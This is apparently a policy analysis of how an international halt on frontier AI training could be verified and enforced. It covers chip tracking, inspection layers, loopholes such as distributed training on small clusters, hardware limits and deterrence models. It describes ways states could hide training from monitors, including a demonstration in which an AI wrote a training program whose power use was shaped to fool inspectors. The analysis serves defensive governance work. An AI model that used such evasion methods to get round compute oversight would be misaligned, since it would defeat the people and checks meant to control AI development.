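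A shadow project could even make cheating more attractive. It would produce the algorithms and model weights most useful to a covert project, and any government with staff inside could try to steal them. Potential cheaters would also learn from its results whether their plans were likely to work. For example, a government unsure whether 100,000 chips were enough would find out without taking any risk.

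A more limited version would avoid some of these problems. The authorities could let a small team look for more efficient algorithms using experiments below $10^{22}$ FLOP, and measure how quickly the team reduced the compute needed to match an old, harmless model. That would help them decide how small a cluster inspectors needed to find, without anyone training a frontier model. MIRI cites early evidence that experiments of that size would have been enough for about two-thirds of recent innovations. They would miss methods that work only at large scale, and any efficient algorithm the team found would still have to be kept secret from governments that might use it.

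## How monitoring is built to catch a determined cheater

A state that wants to break a halt could train a model on undeclared chips at a military base, or hide the work in a data centre that inspectors visit every week. Baker and colleagues' design rule is that a rational cheater takes the route where inspectors are least likely to catch it, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance on that route, however good the monitoring is elsewhere.

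### Four routes to guard

Their RAND paper sets two goals for inspectors. Inspectors must confirm that a state's declared large-scale computing complies with the rules, and that the state does no undeclared large-scale computing. A state could defeat each goal in two ways, so inspectors have four claims to check.

| What inspectors must confirm | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|
| Declared work is what the state says it is | It describes a forbidden training run as something else |
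| Declared work obeys the rules | It describes the run honestly and hopes nobody notices that it breaks a rule |
| Known data centres do no undeclared work | It leaves a job out of the records |
| There are no hidden data centres or collections of chips | It uses chips that inspectors don't know about |

Suppose monitoring would catch 90 per cent of violations on each of the first three routes but only 25 per cent on the fourth, hidden chips. The cheater would use hidden chips and succeed three times out of four. Raising the detection rate on the other routes to 99 per cent would not change this. Detecting 35 per cent of violations that use hidden chips would, because cheating stops being worthwhile at 32 per cent in Gan's baseline.

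Existing proposals often focus on the kinds of cheating that are easier to guard against. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they put more emphasis on controlling chips already under monitoring than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. Two of the eight list no measure for finding hidden chips.

A cheater might not take the route where monitoring is weakest, either because a riskier route is cheaper or because it doesn't know which route is weakest. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping some details of the monitoring secret to make the weakest route harder to identify, while publishing enough for both sides to test the monitoring. A cheater could also combine routes, doing half of a forbidden run on hidden chips and half in a declared data centre. To prevent this, inspectors could check each route for violations half as large as the one they are trying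 to stop.

### RAND's six layers

Baker and colleagues group verification methods into six layers, three of which rely on equipment and three on people. Each layer could in principle cover all four routes on its own.

The on-chip layer uses security features inside the AI chips. One of these, secure boot, lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced which model. This layer would be most useful against false descriptions of declared work and jobs missing from the records. Developers have released a limited version of it, but the cheating state would have physical control of the chips. Such security features also have a poor record. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's features of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't repair flawed hardware after it leaves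 the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Network taps, the second layer, are separate devices that record some of the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. They address the same two violations. Cankaya and colleagues designed a tap for the cables leaving a data centre. Taps between individual chips would reveal more, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware around the chips. Nobody has yet shown how to confirm from such recordings that a data centre ran only the declared jobs.

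The third layer uses sensors that measure signals such as power consumption. From these measurements, inspectors would estimate how much computing the chips had done and check that the declared jobs accounted for nearly all of it. They would also rerun random parts of those jobs on a secure cluster to confirm the declarations. Operators could fit the sensors to existing chips, but the analysis still has unsolved problems and will never be exact. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a 5 per cent margin of error could hide the work of 5,000 chips. In 90 days those chips could perform about $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, 15 times the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold.

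The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff. They can expose any violation that enough people know about, including an attempt to tamper with the equipment. None of them requires new technology, so states could start using them quickly. Intelligence agencies also don't need the suspected state's cooperation. But nobody knows how well these three layers would work against a small group of loyal, closely watched staff.

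Baker and colleagues say their work is early and has not yet been formally peer reviewed. It covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so some violations of a halt as strict as the MIRI draft would be too small for the six layers to catch reliably.

### How much several layers add

If six independent checks each catch 30 per cent of violations, a violation escapes all of them with probability $0.7^6$, or about 12 per cent, so together they catch about 88 per cent. That exceeds the 70 per cent needed to deter a government that sees no danger in AI, although each check alone falls short of even Gan's 32 per cent threshold.

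The real figure would be lower because several checks can fail for the same reason. A cheater that restricted the work to 20 trusted officers would weaken the whistleblower programme, the interviews and the intelligence effort at once. One compromised supplier could undermine several kinds of equipment. The table uses illustrative figures to show the effect when a single shared failure can defeat all six checks, while each still catches 30 per cent of violations overall.

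| Chance of a failure that defeats every check | Violations that at least one check catches |
|---|---|
| 0% | 88% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 30% |

In the last row all six checks succeed or fail together, so six are no better than one.

The layers also don't cover every route equally. Certificates, taps and power sensors can't detect an old chip in a warehouse where nobody has installed them. If only the three layers based on people could find that chip, the same arithmetic would give a 66 per cent chance of detection instead of 88, before any allowance for shared failures. To raise the chance of catching a cheater, inspectors need to keep chips from reaching the warehouse.

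### Hidden stockpiles: counting and gathering chips

The best place to stop a new stockpile is the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Any factory they couldn't track would have to stop production. If this worked, inspectors would only have to search for hidden chips made before the agreement.

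Arms inspectors have watched a factory this closely before. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They watched every truck that left, to confirm that none carried the banned SS-20. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

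AI chips would be harder to track than missiles after they left the factory. A missile needs a large vehicle, while a person can carry several chips in a bag, so counting chips at the gate would be useful only if somebody also checked that they arrived. The politics would also be harder. The United States and the Soviet Union each opened one of their own factories to inspectors, but most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for its chip factories.

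Existing chips need a different approach. Scher and colleagues would have intelligence and law-enforcement agencies trace them through sales records, mandatory reports and electricity use, then gather them into monitored facilities. Some developers of verification schemes would focus on new chips because these will soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

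Scher and Thiergart also recommend tracking chips rather than hunting for secret data centres, because developers may be able to connect many small sites into one large project. After an initial count, inspectors could install cameras and return to check that the chips were still there.

Inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip. Suppose a state declares a million chips and then removes 10,000. If inspectors check 300 chips chosen at random from the register, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If the state removes only 1,000, they need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. This works only if the state can't pass off a substitute as the missing chip, so each chip needs an identity that is hard to fake. Sampling also can't detect chips that were never on the register, which is why the MIRI estimate still allows for 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents to escape.

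Gathering chips together makes the remaining violations easier to see. When every legal cluster above a certain size is in a known building, any cluster that large elsewhere is a violation, and inspectors don't have to prove what it was computing. They can also cut power to an entire facility if necessary. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the MIRI draft includes this kind of consolidation.

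### Forbidden work in declared data centres

The obvious alternative for a state with few hidden chips is to cheat in its declared data centres. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a developer seeking approval for a medium-sized training run would have to give inspectors supervised access to all of its code and data, and an estimate of the compute it would use. Inspectors from both the United States and China would be at the site, and either side could refuse permission. They could also ask for copies of the model during training, but couldn't take any data out of the building.

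The MIRI draft's joint approval is consistent with past agreements between two powers. In a database of 33 treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors nearly half the time. They favour a new international inspectorate for AI, partly because hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to organise and a neutral body's findings would be harder to dismiss. The MIRI draft has both a joint technical body and separate American and Chinese checks.

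Requiring approval doesn't stop a training run that the developer doesn't report. One defence is to make data centres bad at training. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, while chips that answer written questions mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still serve customers, but would struggle to take part in a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building and its cables, but not to the operator's code.

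Inspectors could also recheck a random sample of jobs. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, points out that a cheater has to avoid detection every time, because being caught once is enough to expose it. If inspectors recheck one job in a thousand, a cheater who disguises a training run as 1,000 ordinary jobs has a 63 per cent chance of having at least one rechecked. With 3,000 jobs, the chance is 95 per cent. These figures assume that the records are complete and that inspectors recognise a forbidden job when they see it.

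Under the draft, inspectors would screen millions of jobs a day. Even if only one honest job in a million failed the check because of a hardware fault or a software error, inspectors would get at least one false alarm a day. The two sides would therefore need to test the system together first, learn what its ordinary errors look like, and agree on how to investigate any other failures.

A less intrusive option is to infer the type of work from power use or other outside measurements. Software can do this accurately when the operator cooperates, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but as of April 2026 nobody had systematically tested it against a deceptive operator. Researchers have since begun to collect the necessary evidence. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites measurements from Nvidia H200 chips that include training hidden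 among declared customer work.

### Work split into small pieces

A cheater could try to stay below every limit by dividing a project into parts that each look harmless. If the parts run on rented chips, the cloud company may notice. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) studied developers who split or modify their work to avoid regulation, and concluded that detecting them is "probably both feasible and practical". The method relies on what cloud companies can see, so it would be much less useful if the cloud company were part of the conspiracy, as it might be if a government were cheating.

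Low limits make it harder to split a large project across small sites. To stay within the MIRI draft's 16-chip limit, a project with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need at least 625 sites, each with its own power supply and maintenance staff. The draft also counts chips in different places as one cluster if they work together or their connection is fast enough.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) acknowledged a gap in this rule. A state could secretly place thousands of small clusters in different buildings and train a model across them over ordinary internet connections. The original definition already prohibited this, but each cluster was small enough to be legal on its own. If inspectors found one, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

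The post reviews the research on training over slow connections and presents a simulator built to estimate how well it would work on a large scale. MIRI then added a second limit, which requires monitoring for any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its computing power is below the first limit. Memory restricts how large a model a small site can work on. According to the simulator, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model over slow connections and requires five times as many sites.

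MIRI says the new rule closes the loophole, but a rich government might accept twice the cost. The larger number of sites is probably the greater obstacle. MIRI expects such a network to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and relies on whistleblowers, inspections and the initial round-up of chips to expose it. The simulator extrapolates from published experiments to much larger networks that nobody has built, so its estimates could change as training methods improve.

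The MIRI draft's limit on unmonitored chips is also too loose to enforce its limit on post-training. The draft counts any further training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training, and prohibits such training above $10^{23}$ FLOP. That limit would stop a cheater from improving a powerful old model. But 16 unmonitored H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed could reach $10^{23}$ FLOP in about six months.

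The obvious remedy is to lower the chip limit, but then inspectors have to look for smaller clusters. The highest compute limit among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared is $10^{27}$ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's. Reaching it in 90 days takes about 320,000 H100s, and a site of that size is hard to hide, but reaching MIRI's limit in the same time takes only about 320. Koopmanschap and Barten find that data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents usually have distinctive cooling towers, while those with 1,000 can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. Finding hidden chips is therefore the first part of enforcement to fail as the limit falls.

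A low limit on cluster size can be worthwhile even if inspectors can't find every cluster that breaks it. A cheater with 320 chips may escape detection but would make little progress. The limit gives inspectors a reason to act on any larger cluster they find, long before it is big enough for a breakout. As algorithms improve, a breakout takes fewer chips, so the agreement needs a quick way to change its limits. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could change them immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

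### Hidden research and large conspiracies

Chip limits do little to stop a team from using small experiments to look for a more efficient algorithm. *Article IX*, the draft treaty's provision on checking the research ban, would instead let inspectors interview researchers who used to work on prohibited topics and keep track of where they live and work. Inspectors could also place permanent auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories and projects whose legal research is hard to tell from the forbidden kind. Each country would need a secure way for scientists to report a forbidden discovery they made by accident.

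The number of people to watch might be even smaller than the 500 that MIRI considered. *Article IX* cites a 2025 estimate by David Luan, head of Amazon's AGI research laboratory, that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the compute needed to develop a frontier model. Auditors would be harder to find, because AI companies would also like to hire people who can recognise a forbidden algorithm. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international arms inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

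An embedded auditor can see only what happens in the organisation where they are placed, and would miss researchers whose government had given them cover jobs elsewhere. Interviews might reveal contradictions in the researchers' stories, but a small group can rehearse its answers.

Larger projects have more people who might report a violation. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. These counts leave out many of the staff who built and ran the data centres. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for 30 people.

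The 1 per cent figure is invented, and the Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that it could be far too high for a closed state. The programme had at least 25,000 staff at its peak and ran for more than 14 years before it was exposed, which is very roughly one important defector for every 350,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a project with 287 people would last about 1,200 years before someone exposed it. One case can't establish a rate, and many of the Soviet staff may not have known what their work was for. But it shows that the size of a conspiracy matters little if nobody has a safe way to report it.

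Baker and colleagues propose a whistleblower programme in which employees see, in confidence, some of their employer's declarations, so that they can recognise a false one. Inspectors would regularly meet employees in person, which would make it harder for a government to isolate those employees. Employees could report anonymously and receive a reward. A government determined to cheat would probably keep its covert project's staff away from these meetings, but the staff's former colleagues and the project's chip suppliers and electricians might still attend.

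AI could weaken all of these methods by replacing the people who might reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems that work as engineers to refuse forbidden work and report it. A cheater could remove that behaviour from its own systems, but the people who removed it would then know about the violation.

### Undeclared sites and challenge inspections

A challenge inspection lets inspectors enter a site that the state hasn't declared when another party suspects a violation. It is useful mainly when inspectors have a specific lead. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that roughly 1,300 to 30,000 data centres worldwide are large enough to hold 1,000 H100-equivalents. If there were 10,000 candidates and inspectors visited 200 a year at random, they would have a 2 per cent chance of finding a particular hidden cluster each year. Baker and colleagues therefore class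 these inspections as a supplement to their six layers.

States may also be reluctant to ask for an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that governments tend not to invoke challenge inspections when a great power protects the suspected violator. Under a halt led by the United States and China, the main suspects would be great powers themselves. In Scher and colleagues' proposal, challenge inspections need approval from the two countries' executive council, which generally acts by consensus. If the consensus rule applied to inspections, either country could block a visit to its own territory. In MIRI's later post, the council's members can inspect suspicious sites or choose sites at random, which would work only if neither country had a veto.

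Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic inspections that begin when monitoring detects unusual computing activity, so that no government has to make an accusation. Some of these inspections would follow false alarms, and each would reveal some information the inspected state wants to keep secret. But if inspections were routine, being inspected would suggest less about a state's guilt, and a government would find it harder to claim that it refused one because it had been insulted.

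### What remains untested

Most of the equipment in these designs isn't ready. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the mechanisms they reviewed would need years of research before they could be used, though physical access to data centres could often replace them. Little money has gone into the work. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one promising family of devices, and a further $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more broadly.

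Much about Plan A's monitoring scheme is still uncertain. In July 2026 a self-described non-expert posted an assessment of the methods that the AI Futures Project proposes for ensuring that monitored chips run existing models and don't train new ones. The assessment set a target of slowing any secret training on those chips a thousandfold. Plan A's most optimistic estimate is that 0.1 per cent of the world's compute escapes monitoring, so if training on monitored chips were slowed any further, a cheater would do better with its hidden chips.

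The scheme would remove the fast network between racks of chips and limit the speed of the remaining network. The assessor estimated that with a suitable limit, a rack would need about a day to send a full update for a trillion-parameter model. But some training methods exchange far less data, and a simple extrapolation from one published example gave only a tenfold slowdown. The actual slowdown could be much greater, because that example had 20 groups of chips working together, while a frontier data centre would have thousands.

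Plan A would also erase each rack's memory regularly, so that a cheater couldn't build up the results of a training run. In an initial test by the engineering company Amodo Design, a wipe that inspectors could verify took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. One of the scheme's designers replied that keeping storage drives outside the racks would avoid leaving data behind and might shorten the wipe to 43 minutes. Nobody has reported testing that version.

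To check that the chips did only permitted work, a separate cluster would repeat a random sample of their jobs. The assessor doubted that inspectors could always tell from a program whether it was training a model. The designer answered that inspectors would only have to compare the program and the model with an approved list, but accepted that the cluster might leak the operator's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, could avoid the leak. In the assessor's small experiments, producing the proof took more than a million times as long as the computation. Checking only one output in a billion might make the method practical, though the two disagreed over how much extra computation a proof would need for a realistic job.

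The assessor also had an AI system write a training program whose power use traced the outline of a reclining man. The demonstration was crude and small, but it suggests that a cheater could disguise training from inspectors who relied on power readings alone.

If a halt began before better methods were ready, inspectors could switch off the chips they couldn't check and confirm that those chips stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the last resort that makes control of declared chips reliable. Better taps, sensors and memory wipes would let more legal AI services keep running, but they would help much less with finding a hidden cluster. Inspectors would still depend on sales records, searches and people willing to talk to find one.

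## How an agreement can make cheating less worthwhile

If inspectors can find only some hidden clusters, governments can still deter cheating by changing what a cheater stands to gain. In Gan's baseline, successful cheating is worth 3.2 and compliance 2.5, so a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the parties could lower the value of successful cheating to 2.8, a 17 per cent chance would be enough, and if they instead raised the value of compliance to 2.9, the required chance would be 14 per cent. These variations are not Gan's, nor are the later calculations that change his payoffs or add to his example.

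### Taking away the means to train

A government that breaks a halt can move fastest if it already has a data centre full of chips that can train models. *AI Breakout Time*, an online post, suggests designing a pause around a minimum breakout time, as the 2015 nuclear deal did for Iran. That deal later collapsed, which the post attributes mainly to politics rather than to this part of its design.

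In an October 2026 working paper, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" to lengthen breakout time. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher and co-author, explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that training requires certain operations that inference doesn't, and that the new chips would restrict them. Manufacturers could also make the chips run only models that had passed safety standards.

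During a pause that might last ten years, governments would retire the old chips as new ones replaced them, so a state that later broke the agreement would have little hardware to use in a race. It would also struggle to make more. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an article by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday that Mint published in English, points out that the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines depends on one German company for mirrors.

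The strictest version would build a single approved model into the chip. *Hardwired* describes an existing example, the HC1 from the Toronto company Taalas, which has the weights of a small Meta model permanently etched into it. Taalas claims the chip runs the model 74 times as fast as an Nvidia H200, though nobody had published an independent test. The HC1 also has some ordinary memory for small adjustments to the model, so even this design leaves some room to change what the chip does. Companies have had little reason to buy such chips because a better model soon comes out, but a pause would remove that drawback.

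Less specialised chips might still be too good at training. Scher and Thiergart thought inference-only chips would take one to four years to develop, and warned that owners could probably convert some chips now sold for inference to training without much effort. Even chips that train very slowly could be a problem in large numbers. If a state had 5 million inference-only chips, each training at 1 per cent of an H100's speed, they would in principle equal 50,000 H100s. That is enough to complete a run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in under ten months at 40 per cent utilisation.

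The old chips are a more immediate weakness. New hardware takes years to design, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that replacing the chips already in use takes even longer. Until then, the hardwired pause would depend on finding those chips and checking that nobody trained AI on them. William Fithian, a statistician and co-author, expects tax and sales records to help find them, but told Nautilus that the tools for checking how the chips are used still need work.

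Fithian also thinks a cheater would need a conspicuously large project. He estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. Needing that many chips makes cheating hard but not clearly impossible, since MIRI's guess for hidden chips goes up to 500,000 H100-equivalents. The comparison is rough because Fithian counts chips, while MIRI measures computing power.

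Better algorithms could make the project much smaller. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, a training run that needed 100,000 chips at the start would need about two after ten years. At half that rate, it would need about 400. A shortage of training chips would probably slow research into algorithms, but existing models running on inference-only chips could still do some of it. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that the pause could last a decade or more only if training efficiency doesn't improve too quickly.

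They also argue that governments would be playing a repeated game, in which the losses after an agreement collapses can outweigh the immediate gain from cheating. This depends on policymakers being patient, and they worry that those in the US and China may not be patient enough. A leader who expects to leave office in two years may care little about losses in the eighth year of a pause.

### Limits enforced by the chips

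A less drastic approach is to keep making chips that can train AI models, but build them to block forbidden work. In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a separate processor to produce verifiable claims about what an AI chip has done and will do. A secure enclosure would disable the device if anyone tampered with it. States could use these devices to verify compliance, and could also load rules that the chips would enforce.

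If the chips only report, a state can begin forbidden training immediately and hope to gain a lead before others respond. Chips that enforce the limit reduce this head start, because the state first has to defeat them or find other chips.

Suppose Gan's example also included a three-month delay while the follower defeated the chips' controls, and inspectors were as likely to notice this tampering as they are to notice forbidden research. The agreement would then remain supportable until about month 29 of the 36-month halt, instead of month 18.9. After that, the leader's scheduled restart would come before the follower could catch up.

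However, the same controls could delay the response. If the leader also needed three months to unlock its own chips after discovering a violation, the last supportable date would be about month 16. This is earlier than with no controls, because the two delays cancel out while the follower's computing power keeps growing. Enforced limits therefore reduce the first defector's advantage only if a compliant state can unlock its chips faster than a cheater can break into them.

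It therefore matters who can unlock the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes multiparty control, in which chips start a frontier training run only after every party has approved it cryptographically. This would keep any one state from suddenly racing ahead with its declared chips. But a state that cheated with hidden chips could refuse to let its rival restart. An emergency rule could let the injured state proceed alone, but a state might then invent a violation to free its own chips.

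Rivals would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs that distrust each other could each supply a security processor for the same device, which would lock if the two processors gave different outputs. Each bloc could then rely on its own processor even if the other bloc's contained a secret weakness. They guess this might raise the security overhead from 5 to 10 per cent. Inspectors would also take apart a sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000.

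A cheater who wants to train a forbidden model has to compromise many devices, but compromising one might be enough to steal an existing model. The controls also do not affect older chips that lack them. Enforcement through chips would therefore be most useful if a state suddenly diverted its declared data centres, and much less useful against chips that it hid before signing.

### How much lawful computing to allow

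Plan A's growing stock of monitored computing power would make a hidden project relatively weaker. In the scenario's covert-project branch, the hidden project has 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 per cent of a world stock of 200 million. If governments had cut the lawful stock to 5 million (an invented figure), the same hidden chips would equal 10 per cent of it. Compliant countries would also have better AI for defence if they could use their growing stock to run more capable models.

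But the same stock is what Tom Davidson calls "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed after five years, the length of pause Plan A proposes, each state could do research 32 times as fast as when the pause began, at the growth rates Gan assumes. A state that expected the agreement to fail would have good reason to prepare its chips in advance.

Plan A's remedy is to destroy the computing power built since the deal. This would require each government to give up chips just when it most wanted them, and to trust that its rival was doing the same.

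Some participants in the online discussion of Plan A would rather dismantle the supply chain from the start. One suggested destroying many of the existing chips, the factories and the most advanced lithography machines, then dispersing the teams that know how to build them. Other states could check much of this from outside. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a chip factory has shut down, and watching for new ones being built. If the agreement later collapsed, a race would start slowly because nobody would have enough chips.

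The main objection is that a small hidden stock would matter more, as it would under any long halt. A member of the AI Futures Project imagined a covert project improving its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold by 2040, while negotiators were still arguing about how to restart. But they thought dismantling might still be as good as Plan A or better, and didn't find the comparison obvious.

Governments therefore have to judge whether a hidden project or an open collapse of the agreement is the greater danger. If they are confident they have found nearly all the chips but doubt that the agreement will last, they have more reason to reduce lawful compute. If they suspect a rival has hidden a large stock of chips, reducing their own lawful compute could leave them exposed.

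A third option is to restrict the growth of computing power while letting algorithms improve slowly. One participant guessed that this could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases. It leaves a cheater less to build on than Plan A does, and limits on chips are easier to enforce than limits on ideas. But progress in algorithms would also help a covert project.

The hardwired pause would allow more computing for customers without adding chips that could train a frontier model. But if the agreement collapsed, a state could still use its inference chips to run many copies of an AI researcher, though it would need other hardware to train what they designed.

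### Making compliance worth more

States have less reason to comply with a halt that deprives them of useful AI. For example, *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that switching off chips that inspectors can't check would end the economic benefits of running existing models on them.

The table shows how such costs and benefits would affect Gan's example. It assumes that a cheater shares in them until others discover the violation, and that the costs and benefits end if the countries return to a race. The last column gives the shortest response window at which both countries would still pay for enough monitoring.

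| Change in each country's payoff while the agreement lasts | Detection needed | Shortest workable window |
|---|---|---|
| Loses 0.5 | 41% | 14.3 months |
| No change | 32% | 6.9 months |
| Gains 0.5 | 26% | 4.1 months |
| Gains 1.0 | 22% | 2.7 months |

If complying left each country an extra 0.5 worse off, the agreement couldn't begin, because the follower needs only 12 months to catch up at the start. If it left each country 0.5 better off instead, the agreement would last until the scheduled restart made catching up impossible. The benefit deters cheating only because others can withdraw it, so access to an AI service that members run together might be a good incentive, while a medicine that any country can copy isn't much of one.

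In *Agreements Have a Clock*, both countries receive the same terms, but a country that is behind may want more than equal treatment. Stafford and Trager's preliminary paper *The IAEA Solution* (2022) models a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up research on a dangerous technology. In their model, each side builds up knowledge at an unpredictable rate and profits from its discoveries along the way, though some discoveries harm both sides. The first to reach a major milestone, such as transformative AI, gains a large prize, and the other suffers a loss.

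Stafford and Trager find two problems with the leader paying the laggard to stay out of the race. If the leader pays in one lump sum, the laggard can keep the money and race anyway. If the leader pays in instalments, it can stop paying once it is so far ahead that the laggard is no longer a threat. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Shared technology avoids the second problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race if the leader stops sharing.

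Whether a deal is possible depends partly on the size of the gap between the leader and the laggard. When near-term AI discoveries aren't very valuable, a laggard that is far enough behind may agree not to compete. When those discoveries and the final prize are both valuable, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. In some cases, a deal is possible only if the gap is neither too large nor too small.

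Stafford and Trager also find that such deals don't require perfect monitoring. A leader that hides a discovery from the laggard usually has to keep it out of commercial products too, and so gives up some of the profit. That loss is less likely to deter a secret military project, which may not need customers.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers civilian nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build such weapons but only nine have done so, and Stafford and Trager think civilian assistance helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to forgo them. They acknowledge that other causes contributed, including protection by nuclear-armed allies. Critics argue that civilian assistance has also helped weapons technology spread.

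An AI agreement could have the same problem. Shared algorithms or model weights would make compliance more attractive but would also help the laggard's covert project. In Gan's model, a follower closer to the leader needs less time to catch up, so generous sharing could shorten the response window. Sharing the results of AI, such as new drugs or supervised access to a model, would be safer than sharing the means to build it. But in Stafford and Trager's model, the leader's promise is credible because the laggard stays close enough to resume the race, and sharing only results wouldn't keep it that close. Their model also allows the leader to keep making discoveries, whereas a leader under a halt would have few new ones to share.

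### Matched safety research

Countries can also make compliance more valuable by using the halt to learn how to develop AI more safely. In Gan's simulation, a year of safety research at the leader's rate reduces the danger at every later stage to 36 per cent of what it would have been. He assumes the follower learns half as fast, so a year of its research reduces the danger of its own systems only to about 60 per cent. An agreement could require the follower to match the leader's effort. Gan calculates that if inspectors could verify that it did, the agreement would be supportable until month 25.5 instead of 18.9.

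His simulation also shows why a country should care about its rival's safety research. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent. If both halt for 12 months and continue safety research, it falls to 27 per cent, or to 7 per cent if they halt for 24 months. These figures assume that all the danger ends when the first country reaches the final milestone, perhaps because that country can then protect everyone. If the other country's development remains dangerous until it also reaches that milestone, the chance of catastrophe is still 79 per cent after a 24-month halt.

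Even a small improvement can change the incentives. If safety research lowered the risk under mutual restraint from 10 per cent to 7 per cent and changed nothing else, mutual restraint would be worth 2.59 instead of 2.5. That would extend the agreement to about month 25.

But safety research can also make cheating safer. If it reduced every risk in Gan's baseline by 30 per cent, successful cheating would be worth 3.5 and an open race 1.36. Countries would gain less by avoiding the race and more by winning it. The shortest workable window would rise to 12.2 months, slightly longer than the follower needs to catch up at the start, so no agreement would be possible.

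Safety research therefore supports a halt best when a country that breaks the halt would lose the benefits of the research. Some methods might work this way, for example if they needed slow outside tests that a covert project would have to skip. A general method for controlling AI would help a cheater as much as anyone. Governments would have good reasons to want such a method anyway, but they couldn't expect it to deter cheating.

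Inspectors would also have to distinguish safety research from capability research, even though the same experiment may contribute to both. A state could request chips for safety work and then use them to improve its models. In Gan's simulation, quadrupling the share of compute used for safety makes learning only 1.5 times as fast, so a request for many more chips would deserve close examination.

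### Rewards and penalties after AGI

These benefits, like ordinary punishments, deter cheating less as AGI approaches, so RAND recommends linking a state's position after AGI arrives to its conduct beforehand. For example, states could agree in advance how to divide some of the economic gains from AGI, and reduce the share of any state that cheated.

Suppose again that cheating gains a state 6 units and that ordinary punishment takes away 1 a month. With AGI two months away, the punishment would total at most 2. If inspectors had a 50 per cent chance of catching the state, the risk of losing a later share worth 12 would cancel the gain. Investigators might also find evidence after AGI arrived, when former staff spoke out or records became available. If that raised the chance of discovery to 80 per cent, the share would need to be worth only 7.5.

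This penalty works only if others can still withhold the cheater's share. If AGI gave the cheater a decisive advantage, the cheater could ignore or rewrite the agreement. To deter a state that thought others had only a one-in-four chance of being able to impose the penalty, the share at risk would have to be worth 30. The penalty is therefore more useful against a state that wants a commercial or limited military lead than against one that expects to dominate the others. The parties could hold some of the shared assets in several countries, though the owner of a sufficiently powerful system might seize those too.

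A guaranteed share could also reassure states that are tempted to cheat as insurance against a rival's cheating. In the version of Gan's game where a lone violator faces a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe, a state must be two-thirds confident that its rival will comply before it prefers to comply itself. If a successful cheater still had to give its victim a share worth 0.3, one-third confidence would be enough, because the state would lose less if its rival cheated and gain less by cheating itself.

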